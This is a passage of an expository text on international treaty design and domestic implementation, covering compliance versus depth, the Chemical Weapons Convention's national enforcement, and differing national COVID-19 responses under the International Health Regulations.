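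Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) define the depth of an agreement as how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it, so a pledge that changes nothing has no depth. Their paper, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, answered a group of scholars who had observed that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement and had inferred that enforcement matters little. Downs and his colleagues objected that states choose which treaties to make. If states avoid treaties that would need enforcement, the ones they do sign will show high compliance and few penalties, however much enforcement matters.

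They illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by three quarters, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, but she has not checked whether her district's orchestras switched to easier music.

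In one model of a trade treaty, two states would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if the punishment for cheating lasts two periods. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so they need longer punishments, and even a permanent return to 100% tariffs cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

The history of arms control gives Downs and colleagues some support. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the Americans were building none, and it let the Soviets finish those under construction. The second allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. But later agreements went much further without any formal enforcement, including the START treaty, which cut the strategic warheads it covered by about 40%. Downs and colleagues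 answer that these cuts may look deeper than they were, because the political system that had built the Soviet arsenal was disappearing. This reply is reasonable for START, which was signed months before the Soviet Union dissolved, but less so for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It also exposes a weakness in the concept of depth, which depends on a guess about what states would have done without the treaty, because a critic who can revise that guess afterwards can make almost any successful treaty look shallow.

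### Why states break treaties

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) is the best-known statement of the opposing view. It argues that states rarely set out to violate a treaty, and that they more often fail to comply because the text is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to do what they promised, or the required changes take longer than expected. The paper therefore recommends clearer rules, help and open discussion, and considers sanctions mostly a distraction because they are costly and hard to organise.

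Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to comply with treaties. They argue that nobody can verify the general level of compliance, so the assumption should be judged by its usefulness. They give several reasons for it. Officials cannot recalculate costs and benefits every day, and bureaucracies follow rules by habit. States feel obliged to keep their word, and they need not enter treaties that go against their interests. This last reason is very close to the selection effect that Downs and colleagues describe. Both sides agree that states tend to make treaties they find acceptable, but they disagree about whether states would comply as well with deeper ones. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention that the parties to the whaling convention complied fully with its quotas, and that the whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high.

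Ambiguity and bad faith are hard to separate in practice. The 1972 treaty on missile defence required certain radars to stand "on the periphery" of the national territory. The Soviet Union put some of them as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably still the periphery, and the United States did not react. The Soviets then built a radar near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and some observers thought the lack of reaction had encouraged them. Chayes and Chayes regard Krasnoyarsk as the one Soviet breach that was beyond dispute. The vague wording left room for the earlier radars, but the Soviet Union also appears to have been testing how far it could go.

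Downs and colleagues find more clearly deliberate breaches where treaties were ambitious. Under the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20% larger than they announced, and the United States converted two ships into aircraft carriers that exceeded the limit. These breaches did not result from confusion about how to measure a ship's weight.

Both sides cite the rules on oil pollution from tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and ships exceeded the limit by three to thirty times. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water. Almost all owners installed them, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. One explanation is transparency, since inspectors can see a tank in port much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues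 stress that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. The case suggests that inspection and penalties work better together than either would alone.

### Participation against depth

If deep treaties deter some countries, negotiators might do better starting with a few committed states. Downs and colleagues raised this possibility in 1996 but said they did not know whether the trade-off was real. They later built a model of it, and Gilligan presents a simplified version in which eleven states prefer different levels of pollution and treaty members vote on one level that applies to them all. The sixth-cleanest state casts the deciding vote if all eleven join, but if only the five cleanest join, the third-cleanest decides and the limit is much stricter.

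Gilligan replies that the trade-off comes from assuming that all members must accept the same limit. In his model, states negotiate a separate limit for each member. Admitting a reluctant state then need not weaken anyone else's limit, because the reluctant state can accept a lighter one. Excluding it only loses its contribution. He cites the 1947 trade agreement GATT, whose founders invited a wide range of states and accepted some very protectionist ones, such as India.

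Gilligan's reply works only for treaties that can set different limits for different states. He drops the assumption of a single level for all, so the trade-off returns in full when a problem requires the same limit everywhere. His model also assumes that a proposal fails if any invited state rejects it, so no invited state can refuse and then benefit from the others' restraint. In the ten-country game, however, if one country refused, the other nine would still do better to go ahead, so each country can expect to benefit from the others' restraint even if it refuses.

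Agreement is harder when restraint costs some countries more than others. Suppose it costs one of the ten countries 35 instead of 10. Under a uniform treaty, that country would receive benefits of 30, leaving it with a net loss of 5, so it would refuse to join. The others could pay it to accept, but its restraint is worth only 30 to all ten countries together, less than the 35 it costs. As a group, they would be better off exempting it. Thompson and Verdier describe the general problem in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*: a single agreement offers every state the same terms regardless of its costs, while tailored agreements fit better but require many separate negotiations.

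Other researchers doubt that there is a single trade-off between depth and participation. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that depth has several dimensions, among them how specific the obligations are, so a treaty can be deep in one respect and shallow in another. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off appears in a group of states' first trade agreement, because the states in a large group want different things. They expect no trade-off in follow-up agreements.

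Harstad compares Kyoto's negotiated targets with the Paris Agreement's "pledge-and-review" method. He shows that a shallow agreement can attract more members, and that this sometimes makes it the better choice.

Suppose each of the ten countries can adopt a half measure that gives every country 1.5 and costs the adopter only 2.5, because the first cuts cost the least. Suppose also that treaty members can penalize outsiders by at most 2. A treaty on full restraint then can't hold more than four members, because staying out of it is worth 7. Staying out of the half measure is worth only 1, so all ten countries join and each nets 12.5. Their total gain is 125, compared with at most 80 under the stricter treaty.

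The half measure is modest but has some depth, because a country acting alone would lose 1 by adopting it, whereas no country would lose anything by adopting the pledge to replace machines. The Paris pledges include both kinds, and the number of signatories does not show how many pledges are of each kind.

### Which problems need uniform rules

Some global problems do not have the structure of this game. Barrett compared deflecting asteroids, eradicating polio, coordinating international time and mitigating climate change in *Why Cooperate?*, a 2007 talk for the Carnegie Council. Barrett's book of the same title (2007) sorts such problems by whose effort counts.

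In **total effort** problems, such as climate change, the result depends on the combined efforts of all states. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so uniform rules are unnecessary, and it is cheaper if the countries with the lowest costs do more. The main obstacle is free-riding.

In a **weakest-link** problem, the result depends on the country that does least. Polio, for example, can spread again from the last country that has it. In a version of the game where every country receives 30 if all ten act and nothing otherwise, the tenth country gains 20 by acting if the other nine do, so it has no temptation to free-ride. But if it doubts that the others will act, it will not act, and neither will they. All ten must achieve the same result, but they can use different methods. If the tenth country is willing but too poor, the other nine would together gain by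 paying up to 180 to help it.

Some problems need only a "single best effort": one state or a small group can solve them for everyone, for instance by deflecting an asteroid. Requiring every state to act would only duplicate that work. States may still argue about who should pay.

In agreements on **mutual restraint**, states agree on what they ought not to do. A ban is easy to make uniform on paper, since the limit is zero for everyone. However, a state that gives up a weapon while its rival keeps it may be worse off than if neither had disarmed, so it will want to be sure that its rival complies, and may care much less whether a small, distant country does. The same could apply to rivals in a race to develop AI. Some bans also treat states differently. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear-armed and forbids the weapons to its other parties.

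International timekeeping is another type of problem, one of coordination. Once most countries use the same system, each remaining country gains by adopting it, so uniformity needs no enforcement.

A single threat can belong to more than one type. Suppose each of ten countries has a 2% chance per year of a laboratory accident that would start a pandemic, and strict rules would reduce that chance to zero. With no rules anywhere, the chance of at least one accident is about 18% a year. If nine countries adopt the rules, it falls to 2%, even though the tenth has done nothing. Preventing accidents is therefore a problem of total effort. But someone who wants to start a pandemic can move to the tenth country, where the other nine countries' rules do very little to stop them. So whether a restriction has to be uniform can depend on whether it is meant to prevent accidents or deliberate misuse.

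### Do countries free-ride in practice?

Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, found that countries passed more climate laws in the year after other countries had passed more. If countries free-rode on one another in the way many models assume, each would do less when the others did more. Melnick counted the climate laws that 199 countries and the European Union passed between 1990 and 2024, and compared each country's count with the number that all the others had passed the year before. The relationship held even after he allowed each country its own trend over time. An index of how strict environmental policies are, which covers 40 countries and runs from 0 to 6, gave a similar result. When the average of the other countries rose by one point, a country's own score rose by about 0.86 the following year.

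His explanation is that governments learn from one another. A government that invests in clean energy cannot be sure the investment will pay off. When other countries adopt strict policies, they signal that they expect such investments to pay off, and a hesitant government may follow. The incentive to free-ride remains, but for some countries the signal outweighs it.

Melnick describes these results as correlations, not as proof that one country's policy causes another's. In any given year, the analysis compares almost every country with nearly the same group of others. Anything that affected many governments at once, such as a fall in the price of solar panels, could produce the same pattern even if no government learned from the others. The country trends account for steady growth but not for sudden changes shared by many countries.

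The finding is also compatible with substantial free-riding. In the ten-country game, restraint lowers a country's payoff by a net 7 whatever the others do, so the game predicts that every country will do too little, but not that a country will do less when others do more. Countries could raise their efforts together every year and still do far less than would be best for all of them. Melnick's evidence counts against models in which one country's effort replaces another's, but it does not show whether the total effort is adequate.

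Downs and colleagues, who argue for enforcement, concede that new technology, changing prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined. They object, however, that governments know much less about how to bring about such changes deliberately.

A treaty might reduce the incentive to stay out by choosing measures that become more attractive as more countries adopt them. Narita and Wagner (2017), in *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements*, give the example of tanker rules requiring new equipment, which was worth more to an owner as more ports complied. In their model of such a technology, either every country eventually adopts it or none does, and in some cases the outcome depends on what each country expects the others to do. A treaty can then succeed without penalties,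 but it can also fail when every country would have gained, because too few believed the rest would follow. Narita and Wagner suggest that a distant target, such as a limit on warming, can help by giving governments a reason to expect one another to act.

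## From treaty text to national law and enforcement

After a minister signs a treaty, a legislature, several agencies, inspectors, prosecutors and judges have to carry it out. Two governments that want to comply can still end up with different restrictions, because these institutions have different powers in each country. The game with ten countries leaves out this difference because it treats each country as one decision-maker that either restrains itself or does not.

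### The two-level game

The political scientist Robert Putnam described the basic difficulty in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A government negotiates with other governments and also with its own legislature, ministries, lobbies and voters, and it can only agree abroad to what it can get approved at home. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win this approval the government's "win-set". Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

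Suppose two countries are negotiating how many times a year foreign inspectors may visit a chemical plant. Country A's legislature would accept up to six visits, and country B's would reject anything below four, so they could settle on four, five or six. But if A's constitution requires a two-thirds vote, and the last few senators needed will accept no more than three visits, no number is acceptable to both countries. The negotiators can still write that each party "shall permit regular inspections". Both legislatures can approve that, since each can interpret it as it likes. Some vague treaty wording probably arises this way.

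A small win-set can also help a government in bargaining. A's negotiator can say that the senate will never accept more than three visits, and B may concede. Other governments did so in 2015, when the United States objected to the word "shall" in the Paris Agreement. Foreign negotiators cannot easily check such claims, so governments have a reason to exaggerate them.

### The ban on chemical weapons

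The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, binds 193 states to the same ban on developing, making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. Many ordinary substances, such as the chlorine used to treat water, can serve as weapons, so the treaty defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Under the definition reproduced by NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, a toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes. Such a chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose.

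The Convention also contains three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what companies must declare and what inspectors visit. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics. Chlorine is not on any of the lists, but the Convention still bans its use as a weapon.

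The Convention's ban binds states, and Article VII requires each party to extend it to people on its territory and to its own nationals abroad. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from an organisation that helps governments draft the necessary laws, adds that Article VI makes each party responsible for ensuring that toxic chemicals within its jurisdiction are used only for peaceful purposes. A government has to complete several domestic steps to carry out even a narrow part of this commitment, such as ensuring that nobody in the country makes sarin as a weapon.

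### Ratification

China and the United States both ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on 25 April 1997, four days before it entered into force. American chemical companies had lobbied for it, partly because they feared losing export sales under its restrictions on trade with non-member states. The US Senate consented by 74 votes to 26 but attached 28 conditions.

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, but the conditions the U.S. Senate attached to ratification had a similar effect to reservations. One condition forbids inspectors to send samples taken in the United States to a laboratory abroad. Congress repeated this ban in a 1998 statute, which also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Critics argued that these provisions contradict the treaty and encourage other parties to copy them. President Clinton wanted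 to ratify the Convention but needed terms that 67 senators would accept. Governments that control their legislatures face no such limit. Israel signed the Convention in 1993 but has never ratified it.

### Legislation

In some countries, such as the Netherlands, a treaty provision can take effect in national law without a separate statute. In others, such as Britain and India, a treaty has no force in national law until the legislature acts. Both kinds of country usually need a statute to impose criminal penalties, and until it passes there may be no crime to prosecute. Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention but had no specific law against making sarin when the Aum Shinrikyo sect released it in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Its parliament passed one within weeks.

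Federal constitutions can make it harder to turn a treaty into national law. In 1937, what was then Canada's highest court held that the federal parliament cannot use a treaty to legislate on matters that belong to the provinces. In 1983, Australia's High Court ruled that its federal parliament generally can legislate on state matters to carry out a treaty. Canada's parliament could ban chemical weapons by itself because criminal law is federal, but a treaty on workplace safety would also need provincial laws, whereas Australia's parliament could carry out both treaties without the states.

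A national ban's coverage also depends on the statute's wording. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Convention's inspections, reports in its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) that some parties cannot fit all the treaty's definitions into their laws. The ban may be a single article in a general penal code, for example, with no room for long technical definitions. A statute that forbids only listed chemicals and omits the treaty's definition by purpose will not cover chlorine.

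Changes to a treaty's lists cause a different problem. In November 2019 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1, after an attack with one of them in Salisbury, England. The change bound every party from 7 June 2020. Five years later only 82 of the 193 had put it into effect nationally, 12 were working on it, and 99 had either not done so or not told the OPCW. Some national laws refer directly to the Convention's own schedules and may need no amendment. Others copy the schedules into a statute, a regulation or an export control list, which the government then has to update. Two governments equally keen to outlaw Novichoks could therefore have different laws for years because of how their legislation was drafted in the 1990s.

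### Agencies and licences

Each party must name a national authority to deal with the OPCW. Every party except Somalia has done so, but the authorities vary greatly. In the United States, the State Department is the contact point and the Commerce Department collects declarations from industry. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes a national joint meeting of ministries and further bodies at local level. In arguing for a new statute, the Indian government cited the need to collect data continuously from factories scattered across the country (reproduced by Indian Kanoon).

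Governments usually give a new task to an existing regulator, which brings its own powers and habits. A trade ministry knows who exports chemicals but may never have inspected a laboratory, while an environment agency may have inspectors but no authority over customs. Ministries also fail to keep each other informed. According to the OPCW, a number of parties still lack a full overview of their own laws on chemical weapons, and a national authority may not hear about a new regulation another ministry has passed.

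The regulator then has to decide who may handle which chemicals. The Convention limits each country to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time and requires it to license the facilities that produce them. But it exempts research and medical laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year from declaration and international inspection. Two countries can therefore both comply even if only one of them requires a licence for 50 grams of a nerve agent.

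Industry pressure can make licences stricter or looser. Hale, Lecavalier and Gupta note in *A 'Conveyor Belt' From International Standards to Domestic Regulation* that firms working in several countries usually prefer one rulebook and press their own governments to adopt the common standard, especially once foreign rivals follow it. Where standards compete, the same firms may press for recognition of all of them, including the weakest.

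### Inspection and prosecution

WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that the OPCW regularly inspects declared sites, can carry out a challenge inspection if a party requests one, and investigates alleged attacks. The national government has to let the inspectors in. In the United States, where the constitution protects private property from unreasonable searches, officials need a warrant if a factory owner refuses entry. A government with fewer legal restraints on its police can order entry without one. International inspectors also see only a sample of sites, so finding a hidden laboratory depends mostly on national police and customs officers, and no treaty has made their numbers and skill equal across countries.

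Prosecution also depends on the courts. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, smeared two toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, who burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute implementing the Convention, and she received six years in prison. The US Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2014. It reasoned that states normally handle local assaults and that Congress had not clearly said it meant to change that. A court in a country with a single criminal code would not have had this reason to read the law narrowly.

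Countries also differ in how far their criminal laws apply beyond their borders. Sweden goes further than the Convention requires and will try even a foreigner for a crime committed in another country.

### The official count

The OPCW uses the term "initial measures" for the minimum laws that every party needs. They include definitions, prohibitions, penalties, controls on scheduled chemicals and a national authority. By 31 July 2025, 130 of the 193 parties had laws covering all of them. Another 36 had some, and 27 had none or had not reported any. The table gives the number of parties that reported each measure in full.

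| Measure | Parties |
|---|---|
| National authority | 192 |
| Ban on chemical weapons | 153 |
| Penalties for breaking the ban | 150 |
| Definition of permitted purposes | 139 |
| Penalties for nationals abroad | 132 |
| All initial measures | 130 |
| Access for inspectors | 118 |
| Licensing of Schedule 1 facilities | 114 |

The last two rows need caution because they cover duties that apply only to parties with declarable chemical facilities, and some parties have none. The pattern is still plausible. Nearly every government has named an office to handle correspondence, but fewer have written the detailed rules.

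The number of parties with complete laws has grown by about two a year since 2013, when it was 107. At that rate, the remaining 63 would need more than thirty years. The count has not risen steadily. OPCW (2019) put it at 122 for 2017, but OPCW (2021) gives 118. The lower figure may be partly because the OPCW had checked some parties' legal texts and corrected their reports. The figures still depend on governments' own reports, and if a party does not reply, the OPCW generally leaves its old entry unchanged. They also don't measure enforcement. Russia has all the initial measures, but the British government holds Russian military intelligence responsible for the Salisbury attack, which Russia denies.

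### The Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines its ban by purpose and requires national measures, but it has no schedules. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) reports that it also has no independent inspection body for its 189 parties. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme while it was a party. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American companies' secrets. The treaty therefore has no equivalent of the OPCW to check each party's laws against a standard list every year and tell it what is missing.

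According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a Biological Weapons Convention working group is again working on verification and national implementation. After its August session, the group had five negotiating days left before reporting to a review conference in 2027. Controls on transfers remain the most contested subject. Some states want easier access to biological materials and expertise for peaceful use, while others want to keep their right to refuse transfers.

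The UN Security Council tried to avoid the need for ratification when it adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004. It used its power to bind all UN members, whether or not they have joined any weapons treaty. The resolution requires every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective" laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors, but it does not define "appropriate effective".

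The Council asked for first reports within six months. When its committee reviewed the record in 2016, 17 of the 193 members had still not sent one, though most of those have reported since. The committee's reviews have found more laws that forbid weapons than measures to account for and guard dangerous materials, with large gaps in biology. Like the OPCW's count, these reviews mostly record what countries have put into law. The Council could impose a legal duty on every country at once, but it could not pass their laws or train their customs officers. The OPCW now offers help with both tasks together because the Convention and the resolution reinforce each other on legislation, chemical security and border control (OPCW, 2026).

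### Incapacity and unwillingness

Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because doing so serves its interests, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get the domestic approval it needs to keep its promise. The two are hard to tell apart, because a government that prefers to do nothing can blame its parliament.

The best evidence of whether a lack of lawyers is holding a government back is whether it introduces a bill once it has a draft. Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that legal help tailored to each country is the best way to close the remaining gaps, and model laws already exist. But 25 of the 27 parties with no reported law have told the OPCW that they have a draft, so a shortage of drafters cannot fully explain why they have no law. Some drafts have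 been stuck for years, and the Gambia, Niger and Somalia have dropped theirs and are starting again.

The OPCW's list of causes includes a lack of expertise, staff turnover, elections that bring in ministers who have never heard of the Convention, disagreement between ministries, and more pressing concerns. Iceland has only some of the initial measures, though it can presumably write a criminal law and has no obvious reason to protect makers of nerve gas. The work is probably a low priority there, which fits neither category well. A government in that position is able to act and doesn't object to acting, but its politicians face no electoral consequences if it doesn't.

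Other evidence can help show whether a state is unable or unwilling to enforce a treaty. If it enforces equally demanding tax or narcotics laws, its claim that it lacks the capacity is less convincing. Exemptions that benefit one powerful company suggest that the gap is deliberate. So does concealment, because a government that merely lacks inspectors has little reason to hide a factory from foreign ones. Failure to reply to inquiries is ambiguous evidence. Only 9 of the 27 parties answered the OPCW's latest request for information, and the others may have been unwilling to reply or may have lacked the staff.

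Syria has had no implementing law under either its former or its current government, and its entry in the OPCW's table is the same for both. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its stockpile, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine. Legal advice would not have helped with that government. Since it fell in December 2024, the OPCW has been in contact with the new authorities, who may well need help writing a law.

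### National risk cultures

European rules are stricter than American ones in some cases, such as genetically modified food and hormones in beef, and less strict in others. People usually cite the stricter cases to support a popular explanation for differing rules, which is that some nations are more cautious than others. On this view, Europeans regulate a technology until someone shows it to be safe, while Americans allow it until someone shows it to be dangerous.

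To avoid hand-picking cases, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, compiled 2,878 risks to health, safety and the environment from lists in the academic literature, merging duplicates, and drew 100 at random. They judged whether Europe or the United States had stricter rules on each risk in every year from 1970 to 2004. A year scored +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if they were equal or the researchers could not tell. Two researchers scored the risks separately, settled their differences by discussion, and weighted each score by how confident they were in it.

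Averaged over all the risks and years, the score was close to zero, with no statistically significant difference between the two. Europe became slightly stricter in relative terms after about 1990, but by 2004 its average lead was still less than 0.1 on the scale from −1 to +1. The individual risks varied much more:

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
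| Europe always stricter | 11 |
| United States always stricter | 9 |
| Shift towards Europe | 21 |
| Shift towards the United States | 14 |
| Back and forth, or more complex | 12 |

The method leans towards finding no difference, since the researchers counted doubtful cases as ties and found no rules at all for 12 of the 33 risks they rated equal. It gave trivial and grave risks the same weight, and it compared rules as enacted, so it would miss a country that writes strict laws and ignores them. The researchers also looked for the strictest country in Europe on each risk, which would tend to make Europe as a whole look more cautious than it is. Despite these weaknesses, a strong general difference in attitude should have shown up in a random sample of this size, and it did not. *The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso, 2014) summarises a later book by some of the same researchers,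 which concludes that both sides apply precaution occasionally and selectively, to different risks.

The political scientist David Vogel sees a clearer reversal, according to an article in The Regulatory Review. In his view, American standards were usually stricter from 1960 to 1990, for instance on pesticides, car exhausts and new drugs, and European standards have more often been stricter since. His cases are prominent and may be the ones that matter most in trade disputes and treaty talks. Even if he is right, a lasting national culture is a poor explanation for a reversal that took about a decade. The Scholars Strategy Network points instead to politics and procedure. American parties polarised over regulation after 1990 and American agencies had to produce more proof of harm, while the European Union admitted Sweden, Finland and Austria, which favoured strict environmental rules.

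Countries with similar cultures also regulate differently. Brookings' *The anatomy of technology regulation* compares Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Britain and the United States, five English-speaking democracies that share intelligence, and finds that each has its own approach to technology. It attributes such differences to constitutional limits, political divisions, administrative capacity and the interests of the people in office. Conversely, Hale and colleagues found that Brazil, China, the European Union and Britain adopted similar rules on what companies must disclose about climate change, although their climate policies differ widely. The same four had weak and uneven rules on carbon credits, for which no single international standard existed.

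A negotiator who wants to predict how a country will carry out a treaty would learn more from its constitution, regulators and record on similar laws than from its reputation for caution. Culture may still affect how much people worry about particular risks. Europeans, for example, may be more worried about modified crops, and Americans about something else.

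## Different judgements about the same threat: COVID-19

In early 2020 every government had strong reasons of its own to control COVID-19, because letting the virus spread would fill its hospitals whatever its neighbours did. A country that spends 10 to control an epidemic and saves itself 15 will act without a treaty, unlike a country in the ten-country game. Yet in the same month, Italy confined its whole population to their homes while Sweden kept its primary schools open.

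Free-riding played some part. *Multi-country collaboration in responding to global infectious disease threats* (Jit, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) points out that a country that controls infection also reduces infections elsewhere and may prevent new variants. A government that considers only its own citizens will ignore those benefits. Rich countries also secured most vaccine doses through bilateral deals. But all governments shared the incentive to free-ride, which would lead them all to do somewhat too little. It does not explain why two wealthy members of the European Union chose such different measures in the same weeks.

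### What the International Health Regulations required

Governments already had a treaty on the subject. The International Health Regulations (2005), which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers, entered into force in June 2007 and have 196 parties. Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Updated* (2026) explains that WHO's assembly can adopt such rules by majority vote, and that they then bind every member state that does not opt out. Most treaties bind only the states that choose to join, so the opt-out rule accounts for much of the regulations' wide membership.

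WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) contains some precise duties. Each party must build the capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks, normally within five years. It must also notify WHO of any event that may constitute a "public health emergency of international concern" within 24 hours of assessing it. WHO's Director-General, advised by an expert committee, decides whether such an emergency exists and, if so, issues temporary recommendations. These may include quarantine, contact tracing or refusing entry to travellers. However, the Regulations define these recommendations as "non-binding advice", and they expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. The Regulations also affirm states' sovereign right to make their own health laws.

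The Regulations aim to control the international spread of disease and to avoid "unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade". Both aims date back to 1851, when European powers began negotiating common quarantine rules for diseases such as cholera, partly because quarantines disrupted trade. Many of today's firmest provisions still protect ships, goods and travellers from excessive restrictions. The Regulations set no minimum for what a government must do inside its own borders once an epidemic has begun, so a government that had the required capacities could have left every shop and school open without breaking them.

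### Article 43 and the duty to justify

Article 43 allows a party to go beyond WHO's advice if its measure gives the same or greater health protection. A party may even use some measures that the Regulations otherwise prohibit, such as turning away a ship. But neither kind of measure may restrict traffic or intrude on people more than reasonably available alternatives that would achieve "the appropriate level of health protection". The party must base its decision on scientific principles, the available evidence and any specific advice from WHO. If the evidence is insufficient, it may rely on whatever information is available.

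If the measure significantly interferes with traffic, the government must also tell WHO within 48 hours and give its public health reasons, unless a WHO recommendation already covers the measure. Significant interference generally means refusing people or goods entry or exit, or delaying them by more than 24 hours. The government must review the measure within three months. WHO may ask it to reconsider, and an affected country may ask for consultations, but Article 43 sets no penalty for refusing these requests.

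The article does not specify who decides what level of protection is appropriate. A government that will not accept a single infected traveller can argue that only a closed border is good enough, while one that will accept a few would struggle to justify more than a test and a short quarantine. Both could apply the article in good faith and reach opposite results. The duty to rely on evidence is also weakest when a virus is new, because there is little evidence yet.

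Fourteen international lawyers met in Stellenbosch, South Africa, in April 2019 to agree on what Article 43 means. *The Stellenbosch Consensus on Legal National Responses to Public Health Risks* (Habibi, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020), their statement, finds that there was no shared understanding of the article even after six international emergencies. During the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, WHO asked governments to justify their extra restrictions, and some replied that these were not "health-related" and so fell outside the Regulations. The lawyers consider this wrong, but the claim has some basis in the text, because the definition of a health measure excludes "law enforcement or security measures".

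### Travel bans in early 2020

On 10 January 2020 WHO advised against any restrictions on travel or trade with China. It repeated this advice on 30 January, when it declared an international emergency. Italy stopped flights from China the next day. Within a few days the United States, Australia and New Zealand had barred most foreigners who had recently been in China. By 27 February, 38 countries had told WHO about measures that significantly interfered with international traffic. WHO still advised against restrictions two days later, but accepted that brief ones might help countries gain time at the start of an outbreak. By April almost every country had restricted entry in some way.

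A country that closes its border gets the protection for itself, while foreign travellers and exporters bear part of the burden. It may therefore restrict too much, whereas a free-riding country restricts too little. In February 2020, several lawyers from the Stellenbosch group argued in *The Lancet* that many of the travel bans violated the International Health Regulations.

Later evidence partly supports the governments that ignored WHO's advice. Jit and colleagues count the early restrictions as a success because they delayed the spread of the virus from China, but conclude that restricting travel to countries with many cases does little to control the virus there. WHO gave every country the same advice, but an island with no cases had much more to gain from closing its border than a country with thousands.

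### How the Oxford index measures strictness

Most comparisons of national measures use the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, a database in which researchers coded each country's rules day by day. Its stringency index runs from 0 to 100 and is the simple average of nine indicators, eight covering restrictions and one covering public information campaigns.

Coders give each indicator a level, usually rising from no measure through a recommendation to a requirement. For all the indicators except international travel, they also record whether the measure covers the whole country or only part of it, and a partial measure loses half a level. The score for one indicator is then:

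**100 × (level − 0.5 if the measure covers only part of the country) ÷ highest possible level**

An indicator with no measure scores 0. Applying these rules to Italy on 1 April 2020 gives the following result.

| Indicator | Level (highest possible) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| School closures | 3 (3) | 100 |
| Workplace closures | 3 (3) | 100 |
| Public events | 2 (2) | 100 |
| Gatherings | 4 (4) | 100 |
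| Public transport | 1 (2), some regions only | 25 |
| Stay-at-home orders | 2 (3) | 66.7 |
| Movement within the country | 2 (2) | 100 |
| International travel | 3 (4) | 75 |
| Information campaigns | 2 (2) | 100 |
| **Average** | | **85.2** |

The index gives an information campaign the same weight as the closure of every non-essential workplace. It also measures rules on paper, so a lockdown that police ignore scores as high as one they enforce. Two countries can have equal scores but different rules, for example if one closes its schools and the other stops its buses and trains. A difference of five points may not be meaningful, though a difference of 40 probably is.

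### Italy, New Zealand and Sweden

Italy tightened its rules as earlier ones failed to contain the epidemic. It sealed off eleven towns on 23 February 2020, closed all schools on 5 March, and ordered the whole country to stay at home from 10 March. By then it had about 9,000 confirmed cases, and patients were overwhelming hospitals in Lombardy. Anyone who went out had to carry a signed form stating the reason, and the police could fine people without a valid one.

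New Zealand had about 200 cases and no deaths when it locked down late on 25 March. It had closed its border to almost all foreigners six days earlier. The government wanted to eliminate the virus from the country, not just slow it. Its rules reached the highest level on eight of the nine indicators and level 2 of 3 for stay-at-home orders, which gives a score of 96.3. By this measure, its rules were stricter than Italy's, although it had a tiny fraction of Italy's cases.

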